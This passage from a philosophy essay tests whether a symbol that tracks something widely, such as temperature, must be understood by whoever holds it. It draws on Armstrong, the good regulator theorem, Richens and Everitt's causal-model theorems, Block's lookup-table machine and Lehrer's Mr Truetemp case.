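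The observer also has to decide which errors count, which Armstrong admits is partly a matter of judgement. If the meteorologist believes a respected colleague's lie, the observer might excuse the error because the meteorologist obviously understands temperature. But that makes the argument circular again, because it uses understanding as evidence of tracking. If every such error counts, however, anyone who ever trusts another person will fail to track very widely.

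It is fairer to compare the meteorologist with the best that anyone could have done with the same evidence. Suppose the colleague is right 99 per cent of the time and the meteorologist, working alone, is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, then when exactly one of them is right, it is the colleague eleven times out of twelve. Believing the colleague is therefore the best policy, and being fooled by an occasional lie does not show that the meteorologist has done anything wrong, though it would if the colleague had a long record of lying. Decision theorists call the shortfall from the best policy *regret*. Using regret leaves less to judgement, but the observer still has to decide what counts as the meteorologist's evidence, which might include a nervous smile from the colleague.

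### Tracking without compensating

Insulation can protect a symbol from interference, so that nothing needs correcting. Weather stations keep their thermometers in white, slatted boxes that block the sun and let the air through. The thermometer stays accurate on a sunny day even though it can't correct for sunlight. The box's designer knew about sunlight, but the thermometer doesn't need a model of it. This is a limited counterexample to the claim that the *agent* must compensate, because the box won't help if somebody lights a fire under it, and a designer can add protection only against disturbances they have thought of.

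Luck is easier to rule out as an explanation for wide tracking. If a weak battery happens to lower a reading by 3 degrees while sunlight raises it by 3, the display will be right by luck. But it will be wrong when only one of these disturbances occurs, and random combinations of disturbances will soon include such a case.

Redundancy is a more serious alternative. Imagine 31 thermometers around a large room, with a display that shows their median reading. The display stays accurate even if any 15 thermometers fail in any way, which covers more than a billion combinations of failed thermometers. It arguably compensates for these failures by discarding extreme readings. It does so without any information about sunlight, batteries or fridges, which counts against the claim that compensating requires a causal model. However, the display can fail when a disturbance affects most of the thermometers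 together, such as a power cut.

### Correcting errors without knowing their causes

Feedback can also correct errors without identifying their causes. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow. When its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat, whatever caused the cooling. But the blood has to cool before the centre can act, so this method always leaves some variation in temperature. Conant and Ashby call it "primitive and demonstrably inferior" to responding to the cause directly. The cow can also respond directly when a stream of ice-cold air blows past it. Its skin detects the cold, so its temperature rises without falling first.

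A thermometer could use feedback by resetting itself every hour to match a better instrument. It would then recover from any disturbance within an hour, without a model of what had gone wrong. But this leaves open how the better instrument tracks the temperature. The meteorologist has nothing so reliable to copy, and has to work out which instruments to trust. To know that a sunlit thermometer is reading too high, they need some information about how sunlight affects thermometers.

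That information might not amount to a causal model. An agent could store that readings taken in sunlight tend to be high, and subtract a few degrees, without representing the sunlight as the cause. To defend Armstrong's argument, one has to show that correlations like this are not enough.

### Dennett's improved thermostat

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes how a thermostat might come to have beliefs about temperature. He starts with an ordinary thermostat and says that granting it even half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on, is too generous, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Someone could connect the same mechanism to other equipment and use it to control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, and its state would then have nothing to do with temperature.

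Dennett then gives the device an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is. He adds facts about geography, so that if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more connections with each other and with the world, and makes it less suitable for any other job, such as controlling the speed of a train. Eventually there is only one practical way to interpret its states, though others remain possible in principle. At that point, Dennett says that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

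The improved thermostat could cope with a sensor in the sun because it could compare the reading with the shivering people. The example illustrates how much internal structure wide tracking might need, but Dennett put that structure there himself, so it can't show that nothing simpler would work. The connections also don't have to be causal, since the device might store only that shivering people and cold rooms go together. Such a device would turn up the heating if a drama class came in and acted out shivering for a play about a polar expedition, even if someone had told it about the rehearsal. A device that represented cold as the cause of real shivering, and a script as the cause of this shivering, could leave the heating alone.

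### The good regulator theorem

Armstrong looked for a general result in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper summarises a theorem they proved: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." In *Connecting the good regulator theorem with semantics*, Armstrong applies the theorem to the greenhouse. He writes that the door alarm models only a break in a circuit, whereas the superintelligent robot must be able to model the many ways intruders might try to fool it.

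Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that responds to each state of a system, where the state and the response together produce an outcome. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. They call this regulator a model only in the sense that its responses are a function of the system's states.

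For the proof, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by slightly favoring the response that leads to the more common one. This is impossible because an optimal regulator already keeps the entropy as low as it can be. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome.

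For example, suppose the weather is either cold or mild, and a regulator keeps a room at 20 degrees by heating it only when the weather is cold. Its responses match the weather, so it seems reasonable to call the regulator a model. But suppose the building is designed so that opening a certain vent keeps the room at 20 degrees in either kind of weather. A regulator that always opens the vent is one of the best, and its response is a function of the weather only in the trivial sense that it is always the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and refers readers to *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2021). Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some of the best regulators are not models even in their sense, though those regulators are needlessly complicated.

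The theorem is even less useful when applied to tracking. Suppose the regulator's response is an agent's estimate of the temperature, and the outcome is the error in that estimate. The errors have zero entropy if the estimate is always right, or always 13 degrees too high. The theorem then implies that the estimate is a function of the state of the world, which is already true by the definition of perfect tracking.

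Armstrong relies on an informal version, that every *decent* regulator must *include* a model of the system. This may well be true, but the theorem doesn't show it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They take this to suggest that the original theorem does not easily extend beyond its restricted setting, and they propose a different theorem.

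### Coping with interference

A stronger result concerns the difference between correlation and cause. Suppose a small light on the wall of a room is on 60 per cent of the time. The room is warm 80 per cent of the time when the light is on and 30 per cent of the time when it is off. The light might be the glow of an electric heater that warms the room, or an indicator lamp that responds, somewhat unreliably, to the room's warmth. The figures would be exactly the same if the room were warm 60 per cent of the time and the lamp came on in 80 per cent of warm periods and 30 per cent of cold ones, so nobody could tell the heater from the lamp just by watching.

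The two differ when somebody interferes. If someone switches off the heater, the room will be warm only 30 per cent of the time, so the best guess is "cold". If someone unscrews the lamp, the room will still be warm 60 per cent of the time, so the best guess is "warm". An agent that relied on the correlation would guess "cold" in both cases, and with the lamp it would be right 40 per cent of the time instead of 60. A thermometer in the sun is like the lamp, because something other than the room's temperature has changed its reading.

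Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must model causes correctly if it copes with enough kinds of interference. In their setting, an agent makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The decision doesn't affect the environment, and no single decision is best in all circumstances. The interference consists of *local interventions*, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are fixing a reading at 30, adding 5 to it, or swapping "on" with "off". The agent must also cope with mixtures, in which one of several interventions is chosen at random.

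If the agent always makes the best decision, its decisions reveal the complete causal network behind its score, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. If its decisions are only nearly the best, they reveal an approximate network that may lack some weak causal links. While the agent's regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to make good decisions under interference.

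The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose the agent can't see the room and scores a point for correctly guessing whether it is warm. An experimenter tells the agent that with probability q someone will force the heater on, and that otherwise someone will force the room to be cold. The room will then be warm with probability 0.8q, so the agent should guess "warm" only if q is more than 0.625. An experimenter who knows nothing about heaters can vary q, see that the agent switches at 0.625, and calculate that forcing the heater on makes the room warm with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8. If the light were only a lamp, forcing it on would leave this probability at 0.6, and the agent would switch at 0.833.

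The experimenter can do the same with the heater forced off to find out how much difference the heater makes. In larger networks, the proof starts with the variables that affect the score directly and works back through their causes. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05 points, it might switch anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, so the experimenter can conclude only that the probability is between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt tried their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and showed that it could recover the causal network from an agent's decisions.

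### How far the theorem helps Armstrong

This theorem supports Armstrong much better than the good regulator theorem does, but its conditions are very demanding. The agent has to cope with every local intervention on every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe. The display with 31 thermometers doesn't meet this condition, because it would fail if someone tampered with 16 of them, even if they announced the tampering. It can therefore track the temperature across a billion combinations of failures without contradicting the theorem. No meteorologist meets the condition either. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent which copes with fewer interventions will still have learned part of the causal network. This is plausible but unproved, and judging by the 31 thermometers, that part could be very small.

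They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which excludes some of what the meteorologist does, such as moving the thermometer into the shade. They think the theorem can be extended to such cases. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions are finely balanced, for example when a variable affects the spread of a quantity but not its average, and only the average matters to the agent's choice.

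A more important objection is that the agent is told what has changed. In the example, it knows that someone may force the heater on, whereas the meteorologist usually has to discover that a thermometer is in the sun. Richens and Everitt reply that being told makes the task easier. An agent that can do the task without being told could also do it when told, by ignoring the information, so the harder task requires at least as much knowledge as the easier one.

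This reasoning is valid, but it applies only to agents that do nearly as well without the information as they could have done with it, which is often impossible. If an agent sees nothing and doesn't know whether someone has forced the room to be warm or cold, knowing about heaters won't help it guess correctly. Similarly, the meteorologist deceived by a trusted colleague did as well as they could with the evidence they had, but much worse than someone who knew about the lie, which is the comparison Richens and Everitt use to measure regret.

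Applying the theorem to the meteorologist therefore means telling them about the lie and seeing whether their estimate recovers. This seems a sensible test of understanding, because it separates knowledge of temperature from skill at detecting liars. Richens and Everitt's own example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To make good decisions immediately, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

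### Pursuing many goals

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent agents don't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model and they can keep looking at it. Richens and colleagues reply with a second theorem, about agents that pursue many goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out repair steps on a machine in a certain order or find an engineer and report the fault.

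Suppose the agent achieves every goal of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Its choices then determine the probability P that a given action in a given state will lead to a given next state, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent switches its choice. Suppose pressing a button lights a boiler with probability 0.8. The agent has to press it 100 times, and can aim for the boiler to light either at most r times or more than r times. If r is small, the second goal is more likely to succeed, and if r is large, the first is. The best agent switches goals at about r = 80, so an observer who finds that point can work out that the probability is about 0.8.

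According to the formula, the error for P = 0.8 is at most 0.057 if the agent is perfect at goals of up to 101 steps, and at most 0.08 if it succeeds half as often as it could. If it succeeds half as often as it could at goals of up to 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.008. Agents that can achieve very long goals must therefore encode accurate probabilities, even if they often fail.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

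However, this theorem helps Armstrong less than the one about interference does. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. A display that only has to show the present temperature has no long-term goals, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model inside it.

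Even an agent with long-term goals may not know what causes what. It needs to predict how the light and the room will change after each of its actions, but it can do this without knowing whether the light warms the room or the room switches on the light. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. They also assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment, but the meteorologist has to infer the temperature from instruments that may be wrong.

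### Whether the agent uses the model

Both theorems show that an observer can extract a model from an agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses one. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the model is encoded in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. They do not claim that the agent plans with the model, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

An agent could consist of a huge table. One entry gives the guess "warm" for the case where someone may force the heater on and q is more than 0.625. The experimenter can work out from this entry that the heater makes the room warm with probability 0.8, but the agent never does. It looks up the entry and produces the guess, much as the man in Searle's room looks up Chinese symbols.

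The model the experimenter recovers reflects information in the table, not just the experimenter's interpretation. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that if an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, we can describe it *as if* it had beliefs and acted on them. Richens and colleagues point out that such a description may be possible even for an agent that acts at random. The theorems about robust and general agents differ because they show that the true probabilities can be recovered from the agent's choices. Random choices would not reveal that the heater works 80 per cent of the time. That information must have got into the table somehow, whether through learning, evolution or a designer.

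Memory limits are also a reason to doubt that a successful agent would be a lookup table. Thirty disturbances, each present or absent, can combine in more than a billion ways, and the table would need an entry for each combination. If the disturbances act independently, an agent could instead store thirty separate effects and combine them. An agent with limited memory that handles combinations it has never encountered is therefore probably doing something like this. The argument is strongest when different disturbances need different corrections. When they don't, a single rule such as "take the middle reading" may be simpler than either a table or a causal model.

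An observer who can look inside the agent can test this more directly. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment on a neural network that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had developed an internal record of the pieces' positions. When researchers altered that record, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for boards unlike those in its training. This is good evidence that the network was using the record.

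Richens and colleagues warn that using this kind of test to prove that an agent has a causal model risks circularity, because the agent must already have one to respond correctly to such changes. This is less of a problem if we already know the information is there and want to find out whether the agent uses it.

We can do something similar with the meteorologist by talking. If they learn that a window they thought faced south faces north, they should stop subtracting a few degrees from the readings of the thermometer on the sill, expect frost there to last longer, and look for another explanation of yesterday's high reading. In a table, changing the answer to one of these questions would leave the other answers unchanged.

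## Cases of reliable tracking without understanding

One way to track the temperature without a model of its causes is to store the answers in a table, but this would be laborious. Copying somebody who has such a model is much easier.

### Copying the meteorologist

Suppose, in an invented case that isn't one of Armstrong's, that the meteorologist types every verdict into a keypad and a screen in the corridor displays it. Whenever the meteorologist corrects for sunlight or a dead battery, the screen shows the corrected number, so it tracks the temperature in every situation where the meteorologist does. But it can't find something at that temperature on request, draw a conclusion or defend a claim, and nobody thinks it is conscious, so it doesn't understand temperature on any of the accounts from Marconi's to Searle's.

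Occasional failures in the cable would make little difference to how much information the screen carries, although Armstrong could object that somebody might cut it. Suppose the room is equally likely to be at any of 16 temperatures and the meteorologist is always right, so their verdict carries 4 bits of information about the temperature. If the connection fails 1 per cent of the time, and the screen then shows one of the 16 numbers at random, the screen still carries 3.89 bits. Armstrong also has his own reason to accept the screen. He uses the meteorologist's written estimate as a proxy for the variable in their head, and a number in a notebook and a number on a screen are both copies of the verdict.

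The screen is a counterexample to the entailment reading of Armstrong's claim. It also counts against the impossibility reading, because many people carry such a screen in their pocket, showing a weather service's figures. The example leaves open a weaker claim, that somebody behind a widely tracking symbol understands what it stands for.

Whether the evidential reading holds depends on what the observer wants to know. If one meteorologist supplies a thousand screens with readings, 1,001 symbols track the temperature widely, but only one belongs to someone who understands it. An observer who came across one of these symbols at random could be confident that somebody understood temperature, but should think it very unlikely that the thing in front of them did. In practice people recognise screens, but they could more easily mistake a talking robot that was getting its answers over the radio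 for something that understood.

The philosopher Ned Block gives a similar example from chess in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Jones plays two grandmasters at once, playing Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply back onto the first, and continues this way. Anyone watching only one board would think he was a genius. Block concludes that a performance that merely echoes someone else's intelligence is a misleading sign of the performer's own.

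A copy also can't do better than its source. Jones's two games are one game between the grandmasters, so he always gets a win and a loss or two draws. An observer who suspects copying can therefore look for shared mistakes. If the screen is wrong exactly when the meteorologist is wrong, it probably has no other source of information.

Making the screen control something doesn't help much either. If someone connected it to the boiler, so that the heating came on whenever the number fell below 20, it would be a thermostat that a child with a candle could no longer fool, and it would make mistakes only when the meteorologist did. But it would still be a thermostat, and Armstrong would presumably have to agree with Searle that its accuracy did not make it understand anything.

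### "Red sword"

The man inside Searle's robot, who privately calls the Chinese symbol for a hamburger "Red sword", is in much the same position as the screen. The rest of the robot finds the hamburgers, and he names its results. Armstrong answers that the name matches hamburgers only while the man is working in the room, so its tracking isn't really wide.

This answer depends on details of the story that are easy to change. An intruder with a real red sword causes trouble only because the man chose a phrase that already had a use, and he could have chosen "blick" instead. The robot could also send him its symbols through an earpiece at home, so that the match continued after his shift. He might still mention "blick" to a friend when no hamburger is present, but everyone uses words this way. A meteorologist who describes last winter's frost over dinner isn't reporting that the dining room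 is cold. Armstrong sets aside the fact that people and machines can think about hamburgers when none are present, and he should do this for the man as well as the robot. With these changes, the man's label tracks hamburgers about as widely as the robot's symbol does, but he still has no idea what it means.

Armstrong gives a better answer when he adds a second Chinese symbol to his example. This symbol appears when the robot gets a reward from eating something that tastes strongly of beef, and the man calls it "Green house". Armstrong thinks that when the first symbol leads to the second in the robot, we can describe the robot as thinking that the hamburger will taste delicious. He assumes that the robot's model includes many conditions, such as that the robot has to eat the hamburger, that the hamburger must be fresh and clean, and that the robot mustn't already be full. The man knows only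 that "Green house" sometimes follows "Red sword", which Armstrong says could be true of just about anything.

This explains why the man doesn't understand, but the explanation relies on what else he can connect with the symbol, not on how widely the symbol matches hamburgers.

A defender of Armstrong could also say that the man understands "Red sword" as his name for a certain shape. If somebody pushed a card with that shape into the room when no hamburger was nearby, he would say "Red sword" and be right. His label tracks the shape even better than it tracks hamburgers, so perhaps wide tracking implies understanding only of whatever a symbol tracks best. But this rule brings back the problem of nearer causes, because the thermostat's state would again stand for the current in a wire.

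The case counts against the same readings as the screen does, because people often handle labels they don't understand. A clerk might accurately file every report of a certain fault under "code 47" for years because a machine stamps the number on the forms, without knowing what the code means, though someone else in the firm does.

### Symbols that only the observer has

The screen and the robot each contain a symbol, but Armstrong's agent, who feels fear and disgust together only when cold, has no symbol for cold until an observer treats the two feelings as one. The wide tracking in this example is also stipulated. A rat in the kitchen could cause both feelings on a warm day, and an observer who relied on them would wrongly infer cold.

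*Finding the variables* describes a more powerful version, in which a superintelligence with access to everything a person senses could estimate the temperature much more accurately than the person, whose own feeling is that it is "kinda hot/cold in here". Armstrong expects that its estimate would probably still be far more accurate than anything the person could produce, even if it could see only the person's short-term memory or conscious states. Because the estimate is a function of the person's internal state, it counts on the bare definition as a very well grounded variable inside the person.

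Most people understand temperature, so to test Armstrong's claim we need to imagine the superintelligence studying someone who doesn't, such as a newborn baby. The baby's skin and eyes receive much of the same evidence as an adult's, so the variable it calculates would track the temperature across many conditions, even though the baby has no concept of temperature. If such variables count as symbols, the entailment reading is false. The impossibility reading would also be false, because every security camera would have symbols for anything a viewer could work out from its footage, such as the weather, the time of day and the price of petrol at the garage across the road.

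These don't seem to be the baby's symbols or the camera's. Harnad requires that meaning not depend on an interpreter, as he also states in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, and that rules them out. The baby's "temperature variable" exists only in the superintelligence's interpretation. It has no effect on the baby that the separate sensations didn't already have, and if the superintelligence stopped calculating, nothing about the baby would change.

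Armstrong's rule against choosing a variable for its correlation avoids such cases, but under that rule a high correlation is impressive only after someone has shown by other means that the variable is the agent's own.

### Block's machine

Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. In his main example, he imagines programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side's remarks are sensible. To keep those remarks consistent, the programmers might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then runs without anyone supplying its answers. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that also include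 the reply, and picks again.

The machine can hold a sensible conversation on any subject for an hour, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that somebody else thought of. But the person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question before replying, whereas the programmers finished their work before the conversation began.

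Block then extends the idea from conversation to everything a person does. He argues that an intelligent creature's senses could deliver information in small fixed steps, like a film made of black and white dots, so that only a finite number of sensory histories are possible in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a sensible action for each history. A robot that looked up each action in this list would take a thermometer out of the sun, tap a flashing display, and say "about 20 degrees" when asked. It would track as wide a range of things as the people who wrote the list.

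It is harder to be sure that this robot lacks understanding than that the screen does. It would pass the naming and definition tests that neurologists give their patients, and it would answer challenges to its claims. Someone who thinks understanding consists in such abilities must either accept that the robot understands or find something wrong with its behaviour. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues that the fault is in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He compares it to a suitor reciting love poetry that another man whispers to him, since it too gives only answers that someone has supplied. The comparison is apt, but a listener who heard only the poetry couldn't tell that the suitor was being prompted, so Block seems right that the difference lies in how the machine produces its words.

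The most common objection to the machine is its size. Block uses an estimate of about 10^30 grammatical 20-word English sentences and arbitrarily supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10^1,500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He points out that the programmers could save space by storing the conversations as a tree with one reply to each remark. If the judge types half of the sentences, the tree would have about 10^750 branches. Even if the judge could choose from only a thousand remarks each time, it would have 10^150.

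A thermometer that used a lookup table would have the same difficulty. If its sensor gave one of 100 readings every minute, and its estimate depended on all the readings from the past hour, the table would need 10^120 entries.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. This answers the entailment reading well, but not the impossibility reading, which is about systems that could exist. Block also suggests ways to build the machine. Perhaps matter is infinitely divisible, so that there is no limit to how much information could fit in a head-sized volume. More realistically, the judge could be restricted to the 850 words of Basic English, and the machine could combine a small table with conversational tricks, since most people's attention wanders during a long test anyway. He admits that such tricks only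 postpone the explosion in size. They also work better for conversation than for tracking temperature, because a machine can change the subject when it doesn't know what to say, but it can't hide a wrong estimate from an observer with a good thermometer.

Another of Block's machines avoids the problem of storage. It predicts everything a certain person would do by calculating the movement of every particle in that person's body, and it could run for ten years on the same equipment it needs for an hour. If the person were the meteorologist, the machine would track the temperature as well as they do. Block thinks this machine wouldn't be intelligent either. But it contains a detailed copy of the meteorologist's reasoning processes, and many people would say the copy reasons too. Searle, who thinks a simulated brain is like a simulated rainstorm, would side with Block. Because people disagree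 about whether the machine understands, the example can't show that tracking is possible without understanding.

None of these machines undermines the evidential reading, because nobody will ever encounter one. Small tables do exist, however, and an observer who asks only a few predictable questions may be getting answers from one.

### Mr Truetemp

Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990) contains a thought experiment about knowledge and temperature, which *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* (2022) quotes and discusses. A surgeon implants a tiny, very accurate thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head, along with a computer that produces thoughts. Whenever the device registers a temperature, he thinks that this is the temperature. He doesn't know about the device, is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about temperature so much, and never checks whether he is right. One day he correctly thinks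 that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer says that he surely doesn't *know* this, because he has no idea whether such thoughts are reliable.

Lehrer was attacking the theory that a true belief amounts to knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Although the case closely resembles Armstrong's, it doesn't refute him, because Truetemp already understands temperature. He can wonder whether 104 degrees is dangerous and decide to drink some water, but he lacks a reason to trust the thought that it is 104 degrees. His tracking, as Lehrer describes it, is also not very wide. The sensor is on his scalp, so if he goes out in the sun without a hat, he will presumably make the same mistake as the thermometer on the windowsill.

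Robert Nozick also used the word "tracking" in his theory of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), which makes the theory a useful comparison with Armstrong's definition. He held that someone knows a thing if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would still believe it if circumstances were slightly different and it were still true. Truetemp seems to meet these conditions. If it were 90 degrees, he wouldn't think it was 104, and if it were 104 on a windier day, he would still think it was. Under Nozick's theory, he therefore appears to know the temperature, which Lehrer would count against the theory.

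Nozick's account of tracking starts with a belief, which already has a meaning, and asks whether it is connected to the facts in the right way, whereas Armstrong starts with a symbol whose meaning is in question. Nozick also needs to consider only situations fairly close to the actual one, while Armstrong requires the match to hold despite sunlight, fridges and liars. A person who is easily fooled can therefore track in Nozick's sense but not in Armstrong's. Nobody could use Nozick's conditions to show that a person understands temperature, because anyone who has a belief about temperature must already understand it to some extent.

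We can test Armstrong's claim by removing the understanding from the Truetemp case. Suppose the device makes a different nonsense syllable come to mind at each degree, such as "dax" at 20 and "wug" at 21, instead of giving him thoughts about temperature. He treats the syllables like a tune stuck in his head. A friend who recorded the syllables and the temperature for a few weeks could then use him as a thermometer. The syllables would be good evidence of the temperature for the friend, even though they would mean nothing to Truetemp.

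Truetemp's tracking would be only as wide as the device allowed. To widen it, the surgeon could have the device receive the meteorologist's verdict by radio, which would turn Truetemp into another relay screen. Engineers could probably build something like this, so the example counts against the impossibility reading as well as the entailment one. Alternatively, the surgeon could fit a device with its own causal model of sunlight, hats and fevers. A defender of Armstrong might then say that the device understood temperature even though its owner didn't, which is what supporters of the systems reply say about the man who memorises Searle's rulebook.

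The syllables would probably soon gain meaning. Truetemp might notice that people put on coats when he thinks "dax" and take them off when he thinks "wug", and begin to predict one from the other. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* mentions an argument by James Beebe that even in Lehrer's version Truetemp's brain must have adjusted a great deal to its new sense, which makes the case less damaging to the theory Lehrer was attacking. The same adjustment would connect the syllables with what Truetemp feels and does. He is a clear case of tracking without understanding only while he ignores the syllables.

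### Repairing the definition

Someone who wants to keep Armstrong's claim can add conditions to the empirical definition so that it no longer covers these cases. Given the example of the screen, the most obvious condition is that the agent must track the referent using its own resources. This can't mean that the agent has no help, since the meteorologist uses instruments that other people made and learned most of what they know from teachers and books. A better test is whether the agent would keep tracking the referent if we cut it off from everyone who already had the answer. The meteorologist would pass this test, but the screen would fail because it would go blank.

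This condition excludes some people who do understand, such as someone who always gets the temperature from the radio. Such a person is not a counterexample to Armstrong's claim, because he claims only that those who track understand. A stricter definition of tracking means only that his claim applies to fewer cases.

The baby and the camera suggest that the agent must use the symbol. Armstrong offers some ways to find such symbols. In a computer program, one can look at the named variables. In a person, one can look at which parts of the brain become active when somebody asks "are you feeling hot?" and which correspond to the answer "yes". People who train themselves to estimate temperatures will develop an internal estimate that matches the temperature better than their feeling of warmth does. An observer can check that they have access to this estimate by asking them to write it down.

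Armstrong admits that other cases are less clear. An untrained person who is asked to estimate the temperature may correct for a fever, but perhaps they made up the estimate on the spot and had no variable for temperature before the question. Someone else may have an accurate gut feeling about whom to trust but rarely act on it. Armstrong can't decide whether this feeling is a symbol that tracks trustworthiness very well, or one of the inputs to a conscious judgement that tracks it badly.

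Whether an agent uses its states seems the best guide to whether it understands them. An agent uses two states if swapping them would change what it says or does in a way that fits their supposed meanings. A meteorologist whose "20 degrees" and "30 degrees" were swapped would open windows at the wrong temperatures, whereas swapping "dax" and "wug" would make no difference to Truetemp.

Block's robot meets both of these conditions. Nobody is supplying it with answers, and what it says about the temperature fits what it does. To exclude it, we need a condition on how the agent succeeds. The natural proposal is that the agent must contain a causal model of the kind that Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns, and that this model must explain its success, so that the same few pieces of knowledge about sunlight or batteries account for the right answers in many situations. This would exclude the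 robot, which has a separate entry for each right answer.

None of the three conditions is redundant, since each excludes a case that could meet the other two:

| Case | Tracks by its own resources | Uses the symbol | A causal model explains the success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat that follows the meteorologist's verdict | No | Yes | Yes, but the model is the meteorologist's |
| Truetemp with "dax" and a device that has its own model | Yes, if the device counts as part of him | No | Yes |
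| Robot with Block's list | Yes | Yes, if its spoken estimates count | No |
| Meteorologist at work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### An audit of grounding

Quigley and Maynard (2026) make a similar proposal in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*. They want to replace the question of whether a system is grounded with a set of separate measurements, which they call an audit. The auditor must first declare the context, the type of meaning, the disturbances the system should withstand and the population of situations from which the tests come. Armstrong's environment set overlaps with much of this. The auditor then checks, among other things, whether the system's meanings change only slightly under small disturbances and whether it can combine familiar words in new ways.

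Two of their requirements are close to the repairs. They call the first authenticity. In its weak form, the mechanisms that connect symbols with meanings must be inside the agent, and in its strong form the agent must also have acquired them through its own learning or evolution. The other requirement is faithfulness, which they divide in two. A system is *correlationally* faithful if the meanings it arrives at match the intended ones. It is *etiologically* faithful if some mechanism inside it arose because it led to success, and still contributes to that success. They measure the contribution by switching the mechanism on and off:

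causal effect of a mechanism = average of (chance of success with it on − chance of success with it off)

For example, if a meteorologist is right 95 per cent of the time, but only 70 per cent of the time when they can't use what they know about sunlight, that knowledge has an effect of 0.25.

Under the audit, the relay screen would count as accurate but not authentic in the strong sense, which Quigley and Maynard call a "cargo cult". They use "parrot" for a system, such as a lookup table, that is accurate but scores badly on etiological faithfulness and on combining words. They tentatively apply the phrase "genuine understanding" to systems that get things right through mechanisms those systems acquired themselves.

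These verdicts seem right, but the measurements don't fully support the one about tables. If someone switched off the table in Block's robot, the robot would never get anything right, so the table's causal effect is as large as it could be. The table fails only because programmers wrote it. If a vast process of trial and error had filled it in instead, keeping the entries that worked, it would be faithful in both senses and authentic in the strong one. It would also pass the test of combining words, because that test compares the system's answers with the correct ones, and a complete table gives the correct answer for every combination. Quigley and Maynard note that their metrics can't distinguish two internal arrangements that produce the same results. Any table small enough to build would leave out some combinations, and an auditor would detect it by testing those.

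History also seems to be the wrong test when a designer has given a machine a good model of the world. Quigley and Maynard would class that machine with the cargo cults, because it didn't acquire the model itself. Block disagrees. He says that if engineers equip a machine with general principles for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it displays is its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents did a lot to shape it. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* similarly appeals to history when it says that Truetemp's reliable thoughts aren't a skill because he never practised, as an archer has to. But suppose that a surgeon gave someone everything the meteorologist knows in one operation. The patient could move the thermometer into the shade, explain why, and work out what would happen to it in a fridge. It would be strange to say that they didn't understand temperature until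 they had learned it all again the slow way. Block's view is better here, and it supports a condition on how the agent works now rather than on how it came to work that way.

### Whether the repaired definition is still empirical

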